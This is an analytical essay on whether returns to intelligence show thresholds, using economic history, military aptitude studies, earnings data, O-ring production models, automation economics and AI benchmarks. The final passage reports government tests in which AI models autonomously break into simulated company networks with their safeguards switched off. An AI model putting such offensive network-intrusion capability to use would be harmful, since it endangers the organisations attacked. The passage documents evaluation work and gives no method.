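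Kremer replies that random errors would tend to hide the relationship, and that population growth rises with population size in all four data sets he tried. The very long averages support him. Growth was below 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, about 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. Over shorter periods, even his preferred figures fit less well. Population grew by about 0.14% a year after 1000 BC, when there were 50 million people, and did not grow that fast again until around AD 1000, when there were 265 million.

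The historical data are also too sparse to show whether the Industrial Revolution was part of the long acceleration or a separate event. Kremer's statistical test shows no break in 1800 when it covers the whole period, but it can show one if the data stop in 1960. He can rule out one rival explanation, that technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect. If that were true, technology would have to grow eight times as fast after each doubling to match the ancient record, but no such speedup followed its doubling after the Second World War.

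The post-war decades are awkward for Kremer's simple model as well, because world population doubled and productivity growth did not. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1992 that existing technology makes further percentage gains harder to achieve. With φ below 1, technology then grows at the rate

gp/A^(1−φ).

If the population stays constant while technology advances, this rate falls. Kremer shows that most of his account of ancient history holds even if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. Under that assumption, population growth still rises with about the two-thirds power of population.

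The change matters more for modern economies. Kremer estimates from the ancient record and modern growth rates that total invention rises slightly faster than population. These estimates imply that each time technology doubles, the population has to be about 41% larger to keep technology growing at the same rate. In this version, steady growth in technology requires steady growth in the number of minds or in what each can do. Kording and Marinescu cite falling progress per researcher as evidence of saturation, but it could instead come from harder problems, even if the returns to greater individual ability have not flattened.

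### A long time for people, a short time for evolution

Believers in a threshold can reply that 300,000 years is brief by evolutionary standards. It is about 4% of the seven million years since the earliest hominids, or 15,000 generations of 20 years. The useful mutation in Yudkowsky's example would take about 875 generations to spread. On that scale, stone tools and rockets appeared at almost the same time, and much the same brain produced both.

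The choice of timescale affects whether the rise looks sudden. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, so one could call its growth continuous. Measured in millennia, though, the Industrial Revolution still looks sudden.

The reply supports a threshold in the ability to accumulate knowledge better than it supports a threshold in immediate power. Early *Homo sapiens* presumably had whatever the threshold required, but humans have lived by hunting and gathering for most of the time since. Crossing the threshold gave them a better chance of adding to what others knew, and the benefits took a very long time to build up.

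Kremer's formula gives a rough idea of why the wait was so long. If population grows by 0.52% a year for each billion people, a population that starts at one million takes about 190,000 years to reach the point where the formula goes to infinity, and one that starts at one billion takes about 190 years. If machines crossed a similar threshold, the delay before large effects would depend partly on how many copies were running and how fast they worked, but there is no historical case in which the number of minds started high.

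## How output varies with ability among people

People who live in the same country at the same time differ in cognitive ability but have largely the same technology and institutions. Comparing them avoids a weakness of evidence from economic history, where knowledge, population and schooling all rose together. If the human range contained a threshold, people below some test score would produce almost nothing. If returns to ability had already saturated, the highest scorers would do no better than those just below them. These comparisons also bear on Grace's question of whether the human range is so narrow that a machine could surpass nearly everyone at once.

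### Ordinary work and study

Psychologists who study hiring have two main hypotheses. One is that more ability always brings better performance ("more is better"), and the other is that ability helps only up to a certain level ("good enough"). In 1990, Coward and Sackett examined 174 studies of test scores and job performance. They found curved relationships about as often as chance would produce if every true relationship were a straight line.

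Most such studies include few very high scorers, so they could miss a plateau at the top. Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings*, looked for a plateau in four large data sets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, one data set covered more than 150,000 students entering 110 colleges, and another covered more than 5,000 soldiers whose work the Army later evaluated. In all four, performance kept rising with ability, and the link was usually stronger among high scorers than low scorers. College grades have a maximum, which should make a plateau more likely, so its absence is good evidence against the "good enough" hypothesis that one exists. But colleges and armies turn away people with very low scores, so these data provide little evidence about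 a threshold at the bottom.

The linear relationship between cognitive ability and job performance looks weaker than psychologists used to think. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* describes how the field treated cognitive ability as the best predictor for over half a century, until Sackett re-examined the statistical corrections behind that belief. Employers tend to hire applicants who score well, so their staff differ less in ability than the applicants did, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance among staff. Researchers had adjusted their results upwards to account for this. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that many of these adjustments were too large, and lowered the estimated correlation from about 0.5 to about 0.3.

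With a correlation of 0.3, workers who score one standard deviation above average perform, on average, 0.3 standard deviations better than the average worker. Test scores account for about a tenth of the variation in performance, down from a quarter. The revision makes the line relating scores to performance less steep, but the line is still straight. It also gives less reason to expect that slightly more ability would transform ordinary work.

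### Soldiers below the usual cut-off

Project 100,000 is the nearest thing to a direct test of a threshold. Between October 1966 and the end of 1971, the US military admitted 341,127 men who would have failed its earlier entry standards, 91% of them because of low test scores. Their median IQ was 83, which about seven people in eight exceed. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, hoped that service would lift poor men out of poverty. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) reviews the research on how the men did.

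| Outcome | Project 100,000 | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Then passed training for a job | 90% | 96% |
| Court-martialled within two years | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Reached the fourth pay grade or higher within two years | 67% | 82% |
| Reached the fifth pay grade within two years | 14% | 29% |

The men did worse on every measure, but most of them passed their training, stayed out of trouble and did their jobs adequately, so these results don't show a level of ability below which people are useless. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Project One Hundred Thousand* (1968) reported that after about 16 months, more than 90% of those in the Army had excellent ratings for conduct and efficiency. Those ratings are weak evidence, because supervisors gave good marks to nearly everyone and officials wanted the programme to succeed.

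Taylor and Vineberg (1971), in *Marginal Manpower*, measured performance much more carefully. They tested about 1,600 tank crewmen, vehicle repairmen, supply clerks and cooks, matched in pairs by length of experience. One man in each pair came from the bottom 30% of the military's aptitude scale and the other from above it. The tests consisted of real tasks and lasted up to five hours. In one task, a repairman had to find and fix an oil leak in a tank, and earned a point for each of 19 steps.

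Men in their first nine months earned about half the points, and men with more than five years' experience earned about three quarters. The low-aptitude group scored lower on average, though individual scores overlapped a great deal. The gap stayed about the same for the first five years, then seemed to close for tank crewmen and repairmen. (Warne's summary names cooks instead of repairmen.) The gap seemed to close in the jobs where experienced men were already earning most of the points, so the tests may have become too easy to show differences between them. Less capable men may also have left the Army or moved to other jobs before reaching five years' experience.

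Taylor and Vineberg also estimated how long each group took to become acceptable, which they defined as reaching the lowest level that nearly all experienced men reached. Low-aptitude tank crewmen took about five years, while the other crewmen and both groups of cooks were acceptable from the start. So if low-scoring soldiers face a threshold, it depends on the job.

Differences were larger in harder jobs. The Navy sent 30 men from Project 100,000, with IQs between 85 and 90, through three courses on repairing aircraft frames, and gave them extra help and time. More than 85% had to repeat each of the last two courses, and six of the 30 (20%) still failed the final one, compared with a usual failure rate of 1.2%. But they were not clearly worse than other trainees in tests of practical tasks such as metalworking.

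A pass mark can turn a gradual difference in skill into a jump in the failure rate from 1.2% to 20%, which looks like a threshold. If trainees' skill follows a bell curve and 1.2% of them fail, the pass mark is about 2.3 standard deviations below average. If everyone's skill were 1.4 standard deviations lower, 20% would fail. The Navy's two groups differed by about 1.5 standard deviations in IQ, so a straight-line relationship between ability and skill could account for the whole increase.

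Combat is a harsher test of ability than workshop tasks, but the evidence about it is poor. The Belfer Center's *Don't Dumb Down the Army* says that Project 100,000 men who joined the Marines in 1968 were two and a half times as likely to die in combat as Marines with higher scores. Warne cites a sample in which 4.8% of Project 100,000 Marines died, against 4.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance, and considers the question unresolved. A higher death rate would not prove that the Project 100,000 men fought badly, since the military sent more of them into combat jobs. Dawson's *The Impact of Project 100,000 on the Marine Corps* concludes that they did not hamper combat operations.

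The project was only a limited test of whether there is a threshold. Just 3.6% of the men admitted under the lower mental standards had IQs of 80 or less. Some may have scored below their real ability because of poor schooling, as half of them read no better than a typical twelve-year-old, and a few probably failed the test on purpose to avoid the draft. The military also gave most of them simple jobs and surrounded them with more able colleagues. The average IQ of new soldiers in the Army fell only from 101.3 to 100.3. The project therefore shows that an organisation can find useful work for men with an IQ of 83, but not what an organisation made up entirely of such men could do.

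### Inventors, mathematicians and top earners

At the high end of ability, achievement shows little sign of levelling off. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) describes a study by Aghion and colleagues of Finnish men who took the same tests during military service. The share who later became inventors rose all the way up the scale of a visuospatial test, from less than 1% of those below the median to about 7% of those with the highest score.

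Inventiveness could increase in a straight line with ability and still produce this steep rise in the number of inventors, because patents go only to people who clear a high bar. The Navy's pass mark has the same effect. If 1% of one group clear the bar, 7% of a group whose average inventiveness is 0.85 standard deviations higher will clear it.

Even among exceptional people, higher scores go with greater achievements. The economists Agarwal and Gaulé studied contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students that is scored out of 42. Each extra point was associated with about 2.6% more mathematics papers in later life and 4.5% more citations. At those rates, a ten-point lead would mean about 29% more papers and 55% more citations. The long-running Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth tested gifted American children at about 13, and the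 highest scorers later earned more doctorates and patents than others in the top 1%.

High scores also help people get access to better universities, teachers and jobs, which may explain part of this difference. Agarwal and Gaulé found that contestants from poorer countries produced less mathematics than equally successful contestants from rich ones, so ability evidently led to more output where other inputs were available.

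These results suggest that the answer to Grace's question depends on the kind of work. Taylor and Vineberg found that after 30 months in a routine job, most soldiers scored within a fairly narrow band, whatever their aptitude. But the chance of becoming an inventor varies at least sevenfold. A machine that improved steadily might therefore pass most people quickly at routine work and take much longer to pass them at invention.

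Income is less consistently related to ability. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them in income. Kording and Marinescu cite this kind of result in support of saturation.

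But the Swedish study measures how able high earners are, whereas saturation concerns how much more able people produce. The two can differ greatly when luck plays a part. Imagine 1,000 very able men and 10,000 moderately able ones, with these chances of success:

| | Very able | Moderately able |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Earn a high income of 1 unit | 500 (50%) | 500 (5%) |
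| Earn a huge income of 10 units | 40 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Average income from these two sources | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Very able men make up half of those with high incomes but only 29% of those with huge ones, so average ability falls at the top. Being very able rather than moderately able still raises average income sixfold. Moderately able men outnumber very able men in the highest income group because there are ten times as many of them overall and some get lucky.

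Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model by Denrell and Liu in which luck has this effect. Each simulated person attempts something repeatedly, and an early success raises the chance of another. The most skilled gain little from this because they already succeed nearly every time. Moderately skilled people who start with a lucky run gain much more, and they far outnumber the most skilled. In real careers, a good first job or a wealthy family could provide the early advantage.

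Selection and pay structures could also produce a plateau. Some very able people choose research or teaching over better-paid work, and others may emigrate or live on business profits that do not count as wages. Linköping University (2023) points out that professors, judges, accountants and members of parliament differ in job prestige but not correspondingly in cognitive ability. Employers may pay everyone in a grade the same salary, or pay executives according to the size of the firm. In each case, wages stop tracking output, so the plateau would arise in the step from output to money.

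The plateau may not be general. The economists Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö examined more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway, and found that ability rises faster near the top of the earnings scale, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Almost no top earners had the lowest test scores, although some men with high scores earned very little.

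In the Finnish data, the average test score is around the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top 1%. Of that top 1%, 29% are in the highest of nine test bands, which the designers meant to hold about 4% of men. In Sweden, the share in the highest band falls steeply among the top 3% of earners. Terviö could not explain why the countries differ. One possible reason is that the Finnish figures include income from running a business, while the Swedish ones cover only wages.

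Two large samples against one make it unlikely that ability stops mattering among high earners everywhere. But they don't establish how much of the extra income ability causes. The Finnish military also tested traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, and these scores have nearly the same relationship with earnings. The two kinds of score correlate at 0.41, so personality may account for some of the extra income that seems to come from cognitive ability.

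### Comparisons between countries

Some psychologists have looked for steeper returns by comparing whole nations. In *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity*, Coyle and colleagues compared each country's results on international school tests with its scientific achievements, competitiveness and economic output. The tests included PISA, which assesses 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. On every measure, a given difference in average score went with a larger difference in productivity among high-scoring countries than among low-scoring ones.

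The shape of a curve like this can depend on the unit of output. Suppose each 100 points on the test tripled a country's income per person. Countries with scores of 400, 500 and 600 might then have incomes of $10,000, $30,000 and $90,000. The second 100 points would add three times as many dollars as the first, but the percentage increase would be the same.

Cause and effect are also very hard to separate. Rich countries can afford better schools, food and medical care, all of which raise test scores. Countries with high scores tend to have more capital and more effective governments, which raise output directly. Adjusting for schooling does not solve the problem, because schooling is both a cause of the scores and one of the ways ability might affect the economy. People also learn from skilled colleagues and work with them, so a country's output could rise faster than its average ability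 even if each person's own returns to ability followed a straight line.

School tests use large, planned samples, though in poorer countries they miss the many 15-year-olds who have left school. Published lists of national IQs are much less reliable. Their compilers have combined different tests from different decades, often given to a few hundred children in one city or region, and have filled gaps with figures from neighbouring countries. Familiarity with tests also varies between countries, so the same score need not reflect the same ability. Errors are largest for the poorest countries, and any claim about a low threshold would depend on data from those countries.

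Even an accurate national average can change quickly. The Finnish military used essentially the same test for men born between 1962 and the mid-1970s, and the average score rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, or six IQ points. A population's genes cannot change enough in 13 years to explain that rise. Better schooling and health are more likely explanations, and a growing economy helps to pay for both. Comparisons between nations are therefore very weak evidence about the returns to general intelligence.

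### Below the human range

The best sign of a floor within the human range is that average earnings in the Finnish data rise much more steeply with ability among the lowest few percentiles than they do higher up. Between the 15th and 90th percentiles, they rise in nearly a straight line. Earnings show no similar pattern when plotted against personality test scores.

Part of this steepness comes from using percentiles. On a bell curve, the 1st and 2nd percentiles are about four IQ points apart, but the 50th and 51st are less than half a point apart. A straight line plotted against IQ therefore steepens at both ends when plotted against percentiles. Terviö found that the steepening at the top also appears on a standardised scale, so percentiles do not explain it there. Illness or injury can also lower both a man's test score and his earnings. Men with the most severe disabilities do not appear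 in the data because armies exempt them.

Output could rise in a straight line with ability among people even if there is a threshold below the human range. On the invented threshold curve in the first table, output is 50, 75 and 100 at levels 8, 9 and 10. Someone who could study only those levels would see a straight line, and would have to assume that it continued downwards to work out that output reaches zero at level 6. In ordinary jobs, output rises so gradually with ability that extending the line would put the zero point far below the range that psychologists have studied. But that estimate also assumes that the line stays straight, and IQ scores have no natural units for measuring how far down the zero point is.

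The slope might also be much steeper without culture. In Taylor and Vineberg's tests, new cooks earned more points than new soldiers in the other jobs, probably because they could look up recipes in a cookbook. The military also rewrote its training manuals in simpler language for low-scoring recruits, and more able recruits benefited too. In both cases, people with modest ability used knowledge that others had discovered, tested and written down, a resource that chimpanzees cannot use and early hominids did not have.

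Everyone in these studies grew up with language, and nearly all of them could read. If the decisive change in human evolution was the ability to learn from others, even the lowest-scoring soldiers were well past it. They were probably also past it if the change was a general gain in reasoning, since they could follow spoken instructions and carry out tasks with many steps. Differences among living people may also have different causes from the difference between people and apes, as some critics of the species comparisons argue. Evidence about living people therefore counts against a floor at an IQ of about 80 and against a general plateau near the top, but it barely changes the odds that our ancestors crossed a threshold.

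## How production can turn small gains in ability into large gains in output

In ordinary jobs, output seems to rise with ability in nearly a straight line, but that depends partly on what researchers count. In Taylor and Vineberg's oil-leak test, a repairman who got 18 of the 19 steps right earned nearly full marks, but the tank might still leak. Where a product works only if every step succeeds, a small gain in ability can bring a large gain in output. Some of the mechanisms that produce such gains have a true threshold, while in others each gain in ability just adds more output than the last.

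### Steps that multiply

Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) describes production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the product. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

If a product needs n steps to succeed and each succeeds with probability p, the whole succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps, a success rate of 50% per step gives an overall rate of 0.1%, 90% gives 35%, and 99% gives 90%. Raising the per-step rate by one percentage point adds 0.02 points to the overall rate when starting from 50%, about 4 points from 90%, and nearly 10 points from 99%.

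Like the power curve, these returns are convex but have no critical level. A 1% improvement in p raises output by about 10% from any starting point. The gains are limited because p cannot exceed 1. A worker with a p of 0.99 can raise the output of a ten-step job by at most about 11%, so larger gains have to come from longer or harder jobs.

*O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Kremer assumes several less skilled workers cannot replace one skilled worker. Kremer shows that skilled workers then end up working together. Suppose a product needs two steps, each done by a different worker, and two workers succeed 90% of the time while two others succeed 50% of the time. Pairing workers of equal skill yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 products on average, while mixed pairs yield 0.90. Firms with reliable staff gain most from hiring another reliable worker, so wages rise steeply with skill.

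In *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, the economist Garett Jones contrasts these jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent worker. He uses the two kinds of job to explain why skill makes a modest difference to wages within a country but goes with huge differences in productivity between countries.

### Longer chains of work

The same arithmetic shows how long a job can be before the chance of finishing it falls to 50%:

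n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Chance of finishing 693 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 93% |

As with copying the stages of a puzzle box, the possible length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it has no critical level either. The last column looks more like a threshold, since a 693-step job goes from hopeless to fairly reliable over a narrow range of error rates. But if the economy has jobs of many lengths, total output can still rise gradually, just as culture can when skills vary in difficulty.

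The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, but errors often cluster. Suppose a worker's chance of success per step averages 0.99, but is 1 on half of all jobs and 0.98 on the other half. The worker then completes a 693-step job about half the time, rather than once in a thousand attempts.

Correcting errors can matter even more. A worker who makes errors in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them is left with errors in only 0.1% of steps. Better checking can therefore let a worker complete jobs ten times as long without getting any better at the steps themselves.

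Correcting errors by majority vote has a true threshold, because extra attempts help if each is right more than 50% of the time and do harm if each is right less often than that. Suppose a step is a yes-or-no question decided by the majority of 1,001 independent attempts. The majority is right 99.9% of the time if each attempt is right 55% of the time, but only 0.1% of the time if each is right 45% of the time. The effect is this strong only if the attempts fail independently, and copies of the same AI model may well make the same mistakes.

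### Costs that come before any benefit

A machine can also be too unreliable to save time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who can do a step by hand or give it to an AI, check the result, and repeat until it is right. Suppose the step takes 8 minutes by hand and each AI attempt takes 4 minutes to request and check. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, using the AI takes 4/q minutes on average, so it saves time only if q is above 0.5. Improving q from 0.2 to 0.4 makes no difference to output, because doing the step by hand is still faster.

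The worker's saving therefore has a true threshold at 0.5, which depends on costs, as in Jones's adoption condition.

More thresholds appear when the AI can do several steps in a row and the worker checks only the last one. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, the 8-minute step follows a harder step that takes 6 minutes by hand. An AI of quality α succeeds at the 8-minute step with probability α and at the harder step with probability α¹¹. The table gives the firm's cheapest option.

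| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Worker does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.7 | AI does the easy step | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both, with one check | 7.4 |
| 1.0 | AI does both, with one check | 4.0 |

Raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 1.3 minutes, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 saves 6.4 minutes. Demirer and colleagues prove that the returns to better AI diminish while the firm keeps the same arrangement, and usually jump when it switches to a new one. Total time still falls continuously as α rises.

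The order of the steps matters too. Suppose a step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Giving the step to the AI takes 8.6 minutes on average, so the worker does it by hand. But if two such steps come one after the other, a single check covers both, and using the AI takes 12.2 minutes on average, compared with 16 by hand. If the two steps are separated by others that the AI does badly, the worker doesn't use the AI at all.

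Demirer and colleagues find that the steps businesses give to AI tend to be adjacent, and that a step is more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do, even when compared with similar steps. This fits the model but doesn't prove that shared checking is the reason. A language model supplied the order of steps in one of their two data sets, though practitioners had documented the order used in the other.

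Large one-off costs can delay adoption further. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas and a co-author imagine that automating a task costs $10 million. If a firm would otherwise spend $15 million on the workers who do the job, automating their only remaining task saves it $5 million. If the job has 20 equal tasks, automating one frees time worth just $750,000. One reader commented that firms might therefore not automate such jobs until outside tools could do nearly every task, and then replace the workers very quickly. But firms differ in size and costs, so they would not all reach that point at the same time.

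*Workflows and Automation* gives another reason for a slow start. Workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

Minimum standards create the sharpest threshold. If a buyer accepts a ten-step service only when it succeeds at least 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 98.95% of the time. A machine that succeeds at each step 98.9% of the time is worth nothing to that buyer, while one that succeeds 99% of the time is worth the full price. The Navy's pass mark had a similar effect on trainees. Whoever sets the standard determines the critical level and can change it.

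### People at the weak steps

The main reply to these arguments, from gradualists, is that people can supply what a machine lacks. If people check its work or take over the steps it does badly, weak machines become useful earlier and output rises more smoothly with ability.

Demirer and colleagues' formula shows how much checking can help. Suppose an AI does a ten-step job and repeats any stretch of work that fails a check. The table gives the average number of checks per finished job.

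| Success per step | One check at the end | Check every five steps | Check every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 64 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 10.1 |

With one check at the end, raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the checker's time more than 900 times as productive. If the firm chooses the best checking schedule at each success rate, the gain is only 18-fold. Returns are still convex, but much less so. The calculation assumes that checks catch every error and take the same time however much work they cover.

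People may also get better at the steps they keep. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. Output is the product of the tasks' qualities, and each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it. Suppose the worker has ten tasks, each with a quality of 1. If a machine takes over one of them, the other nine each get 11% more time, and their combined quality rises to (10/9)⁹, or 2.58. Output therefore increases as long as the machine does its task with a quality above 0.39.

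This benefit depends heavily on assuming that more time always improves the work. If a worker already succeeds at each task 99% of the time, extra time can raise the success rate on the other nine tasks to 100% at most. The machine must then succeed at least 90% of the time to avoid lowering output. Weak machines are therefore most useful where people are short of time and far from perfect.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, even if machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating others. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that the remaining human work becomes more valuable as machines improve. If machines do nine of ten steps with a 0.9 chance of success on each, a person who improves from 0.8 to 0.9 on the tenth raises the overall success rate by 3.9 percentage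 points. If the machines' chance of success on each step is 0.99, the same improvement raises it by 9.1 points.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Amodei's suggestion that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. If workers spend the whole day on that 10%, each can produce ten times as much, or a hundred times as much if AI automates 99%. These gains rise more steeply as the human share shrinks, with no threshold before full automation. They also require customers who want the extra output. *GATE* (2025) models automation across the whole economy. In the model, people move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and the faster they move, the less those tasks limit output.

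But people cannot always fill the gaps. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) consider problems that need two kinds of knowledge. Suppose that an AI knows enough of the first kind for 90% of problems and enough of the second for 30%, while a person knows enough for 40% and 80%, and that the two requirements are independent. Together they solve 72% of problems if they can combine partial solutions, but only 47% if one of them has to solve the whole problem.

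The person's time also limits how many machines can get help. In the same model, one person can support

1/[c(1 − F)]

machines, where F is the share of problems a machine solves alone and c is the share of the person's time that each request takes. If c is a tenth, one person can support 20 machines when F is 50%, 100 when it is 90% and 1,000 when it is 99%. Supervision therefore also produces steep returns without a critical level.

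Better machines may even make people less careful. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that output can fall when an AI becomes more capable but no more reliable. For example, an AI might work nine times out of ten, and workers might have to choose their effort before they know whether it will work. If it can do half the job, they may do only the other half, so average output falls from 100% of the job to 95%. If it can do the whole job, they may save themselves the effort and do nothing, so average output falls to 90% because none of the job gets done when the AI fails.

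### A threshold for wages

As machines take over more tasks, people have fewer weak steps left to fill. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a critical level of automation for wages. In their model, K is the amount of capital, including machines, and L is the number of workers. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on any automated task. The critical share of automated tasks is

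K/(K + L).

Below this share, workers do only the tasks that machines cannot do, and each earns more than a unit of capital. Above it, there are too few such tasks to occupy everyone, so some workers have to compete with machines, which lowers all wages to what a unit of capital earns.

One example has ten times as much capital as labour, and its tasks are strong complements. The table uses Korinek and Suh's formulas, with output and wages each equal to 1 before automation.

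| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages start to fall at about 83% automation and are down about 85% by 91%. Output rises until 91% and then stays level, because further automation adds nothing without more capital. Steady improvement in machines could therefore cause a sudden fall in wages without any jump in ability or output.

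The critical share depends on the supply of capital, so investment can raise it. The share is 99% when there is a hundred times as much capital as labour. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep rising if enough difficult tasks remain and capital grows fast enough, but that they collapse if machines can do everything.

### The condition for runaway research

AI research could speed up without limit if better AI raises research productivity enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) works out the condition for this when the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. The condition corresponds to k exceeding 1 in a nuclear pile.

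Tadepalli uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" for how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Improving only one of them raises research capacity by a limited amount. As in Jones's model, the tasks left to people limit the gains from efficiency. If AI can do half of all tasks, even unlimited efficiency raises research capacity only about sixfold under Tadepalli's main assumptions. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power has to be spread across all of them. A laboratory whose chips can do as much work as its human staff can then at most double its capacity.

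Each advance also makes the next one harder to find, so both must improve fast enough to make up for that. Let g_R be the growth rate of research input, g_E the growth rate of efficiency, and g_H the rate at which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Progress runs away only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

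g_E/g_R and g_H/[(1 − σ)g_R].

Each doubling of total research effort must more than double both efficiency and the limit that human tasks place on research capacity.

Tadepalli estimates from recent data that the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is 3.45. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Progress runs away in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

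The condition depends on rates of improvement, so no particular level of ability triggers the explosion. In the model, the starting level affects when progress accelerates, but not whether it eventually does. If the condition were only barely met, progress would accelerate slowly. With a lower ratio of 1.07, each doubling of total research effort eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by about 5%, while with a ratio of 0.93, each doubling lowers it by about 5%. After ten doublings, the growth rate would be 62% higher in the first case and 38% lower in the second.

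The estimates rely on data from different periods. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent an explosion. It leaves out full automation too, and treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency, so an explosion could happen in ways the model doesn't cover.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes instead that once machines can do all the work that growth depends on, each extra unit of computing power adds the same amount of output. Automated science then advances at a rate set by the growth of computing power, without runaway acceleration. But Restrepo assumes that the computing power needed for each kind of work eventually stops falling, whereas in Tadepalli's model efficiency can keep improving indefinitely.

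## Whether AI systems become valuable suddenly or by degrees

Fossils show human ancestors at only a few levels of ability, and studies of living people cover a narrow range. AI provides a fuller record because developers release more capable systems every few months, researchers give them the same tests, and customers decide what they are worth.

Whether AI becomes valuable suddenly depends on what is being measured. A system can go from always failing a task to always succeeding between one release and the next, while its effect on a whole job or on the economy changes gradually.

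### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as developers made them larger. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, models got almost nothing right until they reached a certain size, after which scores rose steeply. Wei's group called these abilities "emergent" and warned that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

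The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that the scoring had created most of the jumps. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer, so a model that got more digits of a numerical answer right still scored close to zero until it got nearly all of them right. When the Stanford group gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly, just by choosing a strict scoring rule.

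This explains how such jumps can arise, but they can still matter. Strict scoring is often a better measure of what customers pay for, since a bookkeeper has little use for a sum with one wrong digit. Partial credit better reflects what the system has learned, so forecasters can use it to look for progress while the strict score is still near zero.

### A network that no model could break, then two could

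The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. One of these simulations, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

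The strict score hid a lot of progress. The first version completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts. If the steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the number of complete runs from three to six.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing power.

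Conditions were easier than in a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of safeguards, at least, does not explain the difference between the models, because AISI switched them off for GPT-5.6 Sol too.

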